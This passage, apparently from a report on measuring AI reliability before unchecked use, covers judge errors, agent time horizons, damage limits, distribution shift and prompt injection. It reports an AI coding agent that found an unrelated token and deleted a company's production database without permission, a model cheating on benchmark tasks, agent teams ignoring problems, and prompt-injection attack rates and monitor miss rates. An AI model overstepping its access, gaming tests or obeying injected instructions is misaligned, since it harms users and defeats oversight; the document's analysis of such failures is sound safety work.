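| Error rate among released invoices | 2.0% | 7.1% |

Even when the models share errors, adding the second model cuts the error rate from 15.5% to 7.1%, but a company that assumed their errors were independent would expect 2.0%. Shared errors also make the models disagree less often, which the company would mistake for a good sign. Bookkeepers can find out which column applies by checking a sample of the invoices on which the models agree.

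Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. Bourigault and colleagues had a small model solve each of several hundred mathematics problems 32 times and took the most common answer. That answer was still wrong about 9% of the time. Random slips would mostly have cancelled out over 32 attempts, so most of the remaining errors were ones the model kept repeating.

AI judges do worst on work whose quality even experts find hard to assess, which is where people most need help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. An AI wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The test kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the final judgments 77% of the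 time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Even the 60% figure is uncertain. It amounts to about 55 pairs out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. With so few pairs, a difference of a few points between two models would be weak evidence that one is better.

Experts would presumably agree less than 77% of the time on ordinary proposals, because the test had already dropped the pairs on which researchers were unsure. When experts disagree this much, an AI judge's agreement with them is a weak measure of whether the judge is right. A laboratory that wanted to release research plans on an AI's approval would therefore have little basis for estimating the error rate.

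### Combining Lean with a measured error rate

In May 2026 Bourigault and colleagues proposed a way to use a proof checker as a judge of answers in ordinary language. The difficulty is that Lean can check only what somebody has translated into Lean. If it fails to prove an answer, the answer may be wrong, but the translation may also be faulty, or the search for a proof may have run out of time. Their method, CovCal, therefore treats an unproved answer as unresolved:

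1. A model solves a problem 32 times, and software groups answers that mean the same, such as 1/2 and 0.5.
2. A second model translates the problem with each of the four most common answers into Lean, and a program searches for proofs.
3. CovCal notes what share of the 32 solutions gave an answer that Lean could prove. It also calculates a margin, the share for the leading proved answer minus the share for its most popular unproved rival.
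4. It accepts the proved answer only if these measures pass fixed cutoffs. Otherwise it gives no answer.

If 20 of the 32 solutions give the answer 129 and 8 give 127, and Lean proves only 129, the margin is 20/32 − 8/32, or 0.375. If Lean proves only 127, the margin is 8/32 − 20/32, or −0.375, and CovCal should treat the proof as suspect.

In a test on 378 problems, the leading proved answer was right 96% of the time when at least three-quarters of the solutions had a proved answer, and 20% of the time when fewer than a quarter did. However, the 20% figure comes from only about ten problems, because Lean rarely proved an answer when so few solutions had a provable one.

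Researchers choose the cutoffs with the binomial bound used for other release rules. Bourigault and colleagues allowed an error rate of up to 15% and a 5% risk of approving a bad rule. With an ordinary coding model as translator, Lean could prove an answer to only 28% of the problems. A test that corrected for trying 125 sets of cutoffs never approved any of them, because after that correction a rule needs at least 49 accepted answers without an error, and only about 32 of the 151 problems set aside for choosing cutoffs had answers to accept. With a translator trained for Lean, proofs covered 79% of problems. The same test then approved a rule in 17 of 20 random divisions of the data, and the rule accepted answers to about 48% of problems, of which 98% were right.

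These results show that the method can work, but not that Lean was worth the extra effort here. A simpler rule that used only the model's confidence accepted answers to 89% of the problems, and 97% of those answers were right. The proofs might help more on harder problems, where a model can be confidently and repeatedly wrong.

The translation is the weak point. A researcher examined a sample of 45 cases from the run with the ordinary translator, and the results suggest that only about 43% of the statements Lean proved expressed the original problem. Many of the others were true but irrelevant, such as the statement that some number greater than 125 equals 129. Experts could check the twenty lines for the Riemann hypothesis very carefully, but a system that judges thousands of answers a day produces thousands of formal statements that nobody will read. Its users therefore also need to measure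 the translator's error rate.

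## Workflows of many steps: how errors build up and how to limit damage

An AI judge that solves a mathematics problem, translates the answer into Lean and searches for a proof can make a mistake at any of those steps. Longer workflows have more steps where something can go wrong. Suppose the invoice company replaces its sorter with an agent that opens the email, reads the bill, matches the supplier, picks the account and pays. Even if the agent gets each step right nearly every time, it can still get many invoices wrong.

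### How small error rates multiply

If every step must succeed and the steps fail independently, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

(1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the error rate at each step and n is the number of steps:

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When errors are rare, the error rate for the whole job is roughly n × e. A ten-step workflow therefore meets a tolerance of 1 in 100 only if each step goes wrong no more than about once in 1,000 times. It would take about 3,000 error-free results to show that for a single step, but only 299 to show that the finished invoices meet the tolerance. The company should test the finished work and use the formula to decide which steps to improve.

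At a *checkpoint*, a person or a verifier inspects the work so far and repairs any errors they find before the next step. If checkpoints repair a share r of the errors, the error rate per step falls from e to e × (1 − r). Repairing nine errors in ten cuts a 1% error rate to 0.1%, which raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

Frequent checkpoints also save work. If the company checked only the finished job and restarted from the beginning after each failure, a 100-step job with 99% success per step would take 273 steps on average. With a perfect check after every ten steps, the agent would repeat only the block that failed, and the average would fall to about 111.

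Agents often do better than the formula predicts because they can recover from their own mistakes. A coding agent that mistypes a command sees an error message and tries again. Fixing the slip takes a few seconds, so it shouldn't count towards e. The errors that matter are those the agent gets no sign of, such as paying the wrong supplier because two suppliers have similar names.

Linked failures can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose each invoice takes 100 steps and 1% of all steps fail, but the failures all occur in one invoice in 20, where a fifth of the steps go wrong. Then 95% of invoices would have no errors, compared with 37% if the failures were independent. But links between steps can defeat checkpoints. If a smudged scan makes $3,000 look like $8,000, a verifier that reads the same scan will probably confirm the wrong amount.

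### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The steps in an agent's job are hard to count, so researchers often measure the job's length by how long it would take a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a *time horizon* as the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

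Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. For any two success rates p and q, the horizons are related by

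horizon at p ÷ horizon at q = ln(p) ÷ ln(q)

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/690. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a user who needed 99% reliability could give it only tasks of about ten minutes or less.

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80%, which allow a test of the model. The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from tdko, a forum user who relayed METR's results at the time, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026:

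| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The model is only slightly too optimistic about the oldest system, but more so about each newer one. The estimates for Opus 4.6 are very uncertain. METR later corrected a mistake in its method, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a revised 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound of 5.3 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes on Ord's model.

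Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. For every model, the best fit had a falling rate. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that an agent's 99% horizon is probably even shorter than 1/69 of its 50% horizon, because giving it shorter tasks avoids fewer failures if many of them happen early.

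How much shorter depends on the choice of curve. METR (2026) uses a log-logistic curve, on which the horizon at success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/p − 1) to the power 1/β, where β describes how steeply success falls. Drawing each curve through GPT-5's results gives these 99% horizons:

| Curve | 99% horizon for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, from the 50% horizon alone | 2 minutes |
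| METR's curve, from both horizons | 29 seconds |
| Weibull curve, from both horizons | 14 seconds |

The gap can be much wider when researchers fit the curves to all the data. According to Ord, the Weibull curve then gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Hamilton found that the two curves fit about equally well and estimated that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A published 50% horizon is therefore an unreliable guide to which tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time.

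### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate seem to fall as it works, even if the rate on each task is constant. A falling rate therefore may not mean that an agent which has started well deserves more confidence. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour on half of its tasks and a 90% chance on the other half. It will succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, while a constant 50% failure rate on every task would give 25% on the two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall because most of the successes on longer tasks are on the easy ones.

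Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the stronger result that measuring one of these curves, however precisely, cannot rule out a failure rate that *rises* as the agent works.

The difference matters when a company decides whether to split a long job. If agents get worse as they go on, several short jobs, each started fresh, are safer than one long job. But if most failures happen at the start, splitting the job creates more chances to fail.

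Zhao tested part of this directly by giving two open AI models the same task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work, but the result is a reason to leave out material an agent doesn't need. It also means a long task is harder from the start, which Ord's model does not account for.

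### What the horizons leave out

METR's horizons are also becoming harder to measure, because the newest models can do nearly all of its tasks. METR now treats any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

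The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI models as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. If so, cutting a job from 30 minutes to 2 will do little to improve reliability.

Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI, while the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the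 best models.

Part of that gap may come from research tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, the gap is too large for a company to take an error rate for its own work from a benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two strongest, real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

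### Succeeding every time

A success rate usually describes one attempt. A company that runs the same job every month also needs to know how often every run in a series succeeds. Researchers call this measure *pass^k*, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an agent has only a 7% chance of completing all 12 monthly runs in a year without a failure.

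Agents tend to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. When METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task near its 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded every time on only 1.6% of the tasks. Across METR's data, according to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

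Repeated attempts also provide evidence about whether the failure rate changes during a task. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that the 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for four successes in a row than for a single success. Zhao shows that a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. The smaller drop therefore suggests that the rate rises, the opposite of what Ord concluded. But the calculation assumes that the mixture is the same at every task length and that a long task begins like a short one. Zhao's own experiments cast doubt on the second assumption, so the question remains open.

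Consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones. If the agent always fails on invoices in two currencies, bookkeepers can discover this with a few tests and send those invoices to a person. Running the agent again helps only with random failures, and only if a verifier can tell which attempt succeeded.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by a group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, divides reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness (coping when conditions change), predictability (recognising when failure is likely) and safety (how bad the failures are). The researchers tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the finding is still a reason to measure the four parts separately. For unchecked work, predictability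 and safety can matter more than average accuracy, because a company can send an agent's doubtful cases to people and can tolerate frequent errors if they do little harm.

### Fixed sequences and agents that choose their own steps

In a fixed workflow, a programmer decides the order of the steps and uses AI only within some of them. The company can test each step, put a checkpoint between any two, and list everything the workflow can do. But if an invoice arrives without its second page, a fixed workflow stops or continues with incomplete information, while an agent can search the mailbox for the missing page.

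That flexibility makes an agent harder to test. It may take 6 steps on one invoice and 60 on the next, so its error rate can be measured only on whole jobs. The worst mistake it can make depends on what it can access, which may be far more than the job requires. An agent that needs the mailbox only to find a missing page can also delete messages if its login allows that.

When people know the steps in advance, a fixed workflow is usually better for unchecked work. The company can still use an agent for the part that needs flexibility. For example, an agent with read-only access to the mailbox could look for missing pages, and ordinary software could make the payment.

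Adding more agents to check each other may not reduce errors. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of AI agents working on software and consulting tasks could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Psychologists have studied this in human bystanders since the 1960s. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

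A team of agents can catch fewer errors than one agent working alone if each leaves the checking to the others. If three agents each catch half of the errors and work independently, together they will catch 87.5%. If each catches only 15% because it relies on the others, together they will catch about 39%, compared with 50% for one agent working alone.

Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. A company that uses several agents should therefore give one of them the job of checking, then test how many planted errors the whole team lets through.

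### Limiting what an error can do

A company can also reduce the cost of each error. Suppose an agent makes a $2 million mistake in 1 job out of 10,000. The average loss is $200 per job, far more than most office tasks are worth. If limits on the agent's actions reduce the loss from each mistake to $2,000, the average falls to 20 cents per job, even though the agent makes mistakes just as often.

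Limits are also much easier to test than rare errors. To test a payment limit, someone can attempt a payment above it and see whether the bank refuses.

The most useful way to limit damage is to make actions reversible. An agent can move files to a bin that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them, and schedule payments for the next day instead of sending them at once. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, so the delay has to be longer than the usual gap between checks.

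*Least access* means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. The invoice agent needs to read bills and propose payments to existing suppliers, but not to change a supplier's bank details. The bank or the database has to enforce this limit, because the agent can misread or ignore a written instruction. Tight permissions also limit the damage when somebody hides hostile instructions in an invoice.

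Software companies test changes on a *staging* system, a copy that customers don't use, before changing the *production* system, which is the live one. An agent can break staging without hurting anyone, as long as its passwords there don't also work in production. Backups need the same separation, because if the agent's account can delete them, one mistake can destroy both the data and the means of restoring it.

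Spending caps put a figure on the worst case:

greatest loss = daily cap × days until somebody notices

The company could let the agent pay bills under $500, up to $20,000 a day in total, and send everything else to a person. If bookkeepers compare the payments with the invoices each morning, even an agent that gets every payment wrong can lose only about $20,000. If they compare them once a month, it can lose about $440,000 over 22 working days.

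These limits work best for money and data. Nobody can unsend a confidential email, and a refund does not undo the harm from a wrong medicine. A cap also won't stop thousands of small errors that each stay below it, so the company still needs to measure the ordinary error rate.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and attached backups of PocketOS, which sells reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software to car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the data. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. Crane had a motive to blame Cursor and Railway, but the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry gives the same outline.

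The agent was doing a routine task in staging when a login credential did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It had no permission to do so, but it searched files unrelated to the task and found an API token, a kind of password for software. Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete production data. The agent used it to delete the wrong volume. Railway kept the backups with the volume, so they disappeared too.

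At least one ordinary limit was missing at each step:

| What happened | Missing limit |
|---|---|
| The agent met a credential problem and tried to solve it alone | A rule that pauses the job and escalates when a login fails |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Access only to the files the task needs, with passwords stored elsewhere |
| A token for managing domains could delete data | Tokens that allow one kind of action |
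| Work in staging reached production | Separate accounts for the two systems |
| One command deleted the volume at once | A waiting period before deletion becomes final |
| The backups went with the data | Backups under an account that the agent cannot use |

Only the first of these limits depends on the agent's judgement. The others would have worked however badly it reasoned, and several could have prevented the loss on their own. With separate accounts, for example, the agent could have deleted only test data. A human reviewer would have had to step in before the command was sent, because nine seconds was too little time to stop it afterwards.

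PocketOS and its customers had about 30 hours of disruption. At first it seemed that Railway could not recover the data, and the newest backup Crane had elsewhere was three months old. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported, and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. PocketOS was lucky, since it had not known that its data was recoverable. A customer in the same position can now plan on two days to reverse the mistake.

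The case is weak evidence of how often agents make such errors, because nobody knows how many similar tasks they completed without incident. But even an excellent record would not have justified the risk. An agent that deletes the wrong data once in 100,000 tasks is acceptable if the company can restore the data in ten minutes, but not if the deletion could close the business.

### Anthropic's figures on sandboxing and autonomy

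The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits which files the agent can change and which internet addresses it can reach. Within those limits, the agent can work without asking permission. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that this had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. People approve nearly all such requests anyway, so removing the harmless ones reduces protection very little and leaves people fewer to read.

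Claude Code's auto mode replaces many of the remaining requests with an automatic check, in which another AI model blocks actions that seem to exceed what the user asked for. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the check mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

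A check that catches 83% of oversteps looks far better than testers, only 13.6% of whom refused a planted dangerous command, although the two tests used different cases. The check still can't replace a sandbox. If an agent oversteps in 1 job out of 1,000, the check would miss an overstep in about 1 job in 5,900. A company that runs thousands of jobs a week would regularly have missed oversteps, and its sandbox, permissions and backups would determine how much damage they did.

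Users also give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

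Reliance should grow roughly this way if users' experience comes from checked results, but the figures can't show whether those results were checked. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the agent, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group. And a user can complete hundreds of sessions without encountering the rare error that matters most.

The same study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if irreversible actions occurred at random, a job with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The company could let the agent carry out reversible actions unchecked and hold the rest until a person approves them.

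## Where the setting is not controlled

Anthropic's estimate of how rarely agents take irreversible actions reflects the work people were giving them at the time. An agent that answers customers' emails all day would take such actions far more often. Other measured rates can mislead in the same way when the inputs differ from those in the test, or when an attacker chooses inputs that cause failures. Some tasks have no fixed list of right answers to test against, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Each of these problems makes only some of the evidence from testing unusable.

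### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose the invoice sorter gets 1% of easy invoices wrong and 10% of hard ones. When 90% of the invoices are easy, its overall error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

When only half the items are easy, the same sorter's error rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, or 5.5%. An entry gate can keep the mix steady, but not every organisation can use one, since some, such as hospitals, have to treat whoever arrives.

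A change in the mix can also hide an improvement. If the company had installed a new sorter in the same month with half the error rate on both kinds of invoice, the overall error rate would still have risen from 1.9% to 2.75%. Someone who looked only at the overall rate might switch back to the worse sorter.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

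Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

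The difference in results seems to come mostly from how the two sides defined sepsis, rather than from differences between their patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and counted each as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and left out scores from after a doctor had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

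Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much this choice matters. They used one model and one hospital, with 77,582 stays, and changed only which of the model's scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
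| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before any sign that doctors were treating it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing in the last row, the only one where an alert would give doctors new information. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, so its apparent skill probably came largely from detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The drop may also be partly due to how little data a hospital has on a patient early in the stay.

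The mix of patients also matters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the original at all four, but the results still varied:

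| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds are the most useful part of this table for anyone planning to copy a release rule. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown this. Although all four health systems had already adjusted the model to their own patients, the right threshold still differed by a factor of more than two. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to do its own testing of the model. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

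A doctor who gets an alert can examine the patient, so unchecked reliance would mean ignoring the patients the model does not flag. At Michigan, 98% of unflagged patients did not develop sepsis. But only about 4% of all patients in the analysis developed it, so a model that never raised an alert would have been right about 96% of them. At these thresholds, the new model also missed 40% of cases. Its alerts are a reasonable prompt to examine a patient sooner, but the absence of an alert is a poor reason to skip the examination.

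### What reweighting can repair

When only the mix of inputs has changed, a company can often correct its old error rate without judging any new outputs. Suppose the validation sample contained 900 easy invoices with 9 errors and 100 hard ones with 10. If half of the invoices are now hard, the company weights the two groups' error rates, 1% and 10%, equally and gets 5.5%. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*.

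The corrected figure is less certain than the old one. Half of it is now estimated from only 100 invoices, so the margin of error grows from about 0.8 percentage points to about 3. Judging another 400 hard invoices would cost $1,600 and reduce the margin to about 1.4 points.

Weighting can't help with kinds of input that are missing from the sample. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a dataset for predicting heart failure that includes only men. Researchers can give more weight to a small number of women, but if there are none, no weighting will make the data resemble the general population. Likewise, weighting can't make up for a lack of Polish invoices in a validation sample.

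The method also assumes that an invoice that looks the same still belongs in the same account. If a software supplier starts renting out equipment and keeps its old invoice layout, its invoices will look much the same even though the correct account has changed.

Faults in a company's own data can make weighting harmful. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will leave. If customers really listen less, more of them will leave. But if a database fault replaces half of the listening records with zeros, the model's input shows a similar fall in activity even though the customers haven't changed.

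Leest and colleagues simulated both events and used importance weighting to estimate the model's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. When customers' behaviour had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01, while assuming that nothing had happened gave an error of 0.12. After the database fault, the estimate was off by 0.16, while assuming that nothing had happened gave an error of only 0.09. The invoice company should therefore find out whether its suppliers have changed or its scanner has broken before it reweights. If the scanner has broken, the company should repair it rather than estimate a new error rate.

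### What shift detectors can and cannot show

A *shift detector* is a program that compares incoming inputs with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ. It takes little effort to run because it doesn't require right answers, but the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it harms the model's performance. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of data fields might hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating one field could make it much worse.

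Some newer detectors try to ignore harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one that works in three steps:

1. During training, it learns a range of slightly different models that all fit the training data.
2. On ordinary inputs, it records how strongly the most dissenting of these models disagrees with the main one, and repeats this many times to learn what is normal.
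3. After release, it raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 95% of those records.

The idea is that models which agree on familiar inputs tend to disagree on inputs none of them has learnt to handle. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detector catches harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, under certain assumptions about how the inputs change. Those assumptions matter because models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. If the software supplier's equipment rentals look like its old invoices, every version of the sorter will probably assign them to the software account, and the detector will give no warning.

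A shift detector can't replace checks, so it is best used to decide when to check more outputs. The monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the running error rate instead, and raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that the rate has risen too far above its pre-release level. Random audit samples serve the same purpose for the invoice company.

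### Inputs chosen to cause failure

An agent that reads web pages or emails will sometimes encounter text that somebody wrote to mislead it. An email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the company's files. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It can work because the agent receives both its user's instructions and the email's contents as text, and has no completely reliable way to tell which to obey.

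An average error rate doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inputs, because it describes inputs that arrive by chance. Suppose an agent mishandles one email in 10,000. A company that gets 10,000 ordinary emails a month can expect about one mistake a month, probably a harmless one. But an attacker who discovers which kind of email the agent mishandles can send only that kind, to every company that uses the agent, and can try to cause the most harmful mistake. Both the error rate and the loss per error in the expected loss formula then depend on what the attacker wants.

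Attackers can also try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. A buyer who read only the coding result would not have learned of the risk in the other setting.

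Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, so a model that resists hidden instructions won't necessarily refuse harmful ones from the user.

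For comparison, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on that earlier model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The tests differ, so the figures don't form a single trend, but for each model the success rate rises with more attempts.

Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it is weaker evidence than the same result would be for invoices. Attackers will design new attacks after seeing what failed, and no sample can represent attacks that nobody has invented. The rule of three would put the attack success rate below about 2.3% only if the scenarios were a random sample of future attacks. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

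Adding more attacks to a test doesn't necessarily make it more thorough. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack with small variations. In the research Zorz describes, training on more attacks even made agents easier to hijack. A better test uses an attacker that adapts. For example, Anthropic tests its browser extension against an automated attacker that tries and combines many methods known to work.

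The invoice company can still rely on protections that hold even when an attack succeeds. If the bank refuses payments to accounts that a person hasn't approved, a hijacked agent can't send money to the attacker. The company can also make repeated attacks harder by blocking a sender after one suspicious message, although attackers can change addresses. Measured attack rates are useful for choosing between models and finding weak settings, but they are not a sound basis for giving an agent that reads strangers' emails the power to do something ruinous.

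### Document review in lawsuits

For more than a decade, American lawyers have relied on software instead of reading every document. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over all its documents on a subject, and a large company can have millions. In *technology-assisted review*, software sorts them into relevant and irrelevant, and lawyers check samples. Williams calls this the one area of legal technology with sufficient evidence behind it.

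The important measure is *recall*, the share of the relevant documents that the software found. Suppose it selects 20,000 documents out of 100,000, and a check shows that 80% of those, or 16,000, are relevant. Lawyers then read a random 1,000 of the 80,000 rejected documents and find five relevant ones. That suggests the software missed about 400 in all, so

recall = 16,000 ÷ (16,000 + 400) ≈ 98%

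The true figure is probably between about 94% and 99%, allowing for chance in the second sample. The lawyers can estimate what the software missed because every missed document is in the rejected pile.

### AI-drafted court filings

An AI that drafts a legal brief leaves no set of rejected precedents that a reviewer could search for ones it missed. Williams cites a New York judge who considers such omissions a major problem with AI-generated filings, which sometimes leave out decisions that bind the court.

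The public record mostly shows invented material rather than missing precedents. A database kept by Damien Charlotin lists over 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal cases, such as citations of decisions that do not exist. These errors tend to come to light because the opposing lawyer or the judge can look up the cited case, whereas missing precedents are rarely noticed.

The 2,293 incidents also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. That number must be large, since in a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints that Williams cites, the share with text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The count shows the problem is common enough to matter, but a careful lawyer's risk could be far above or below the average.

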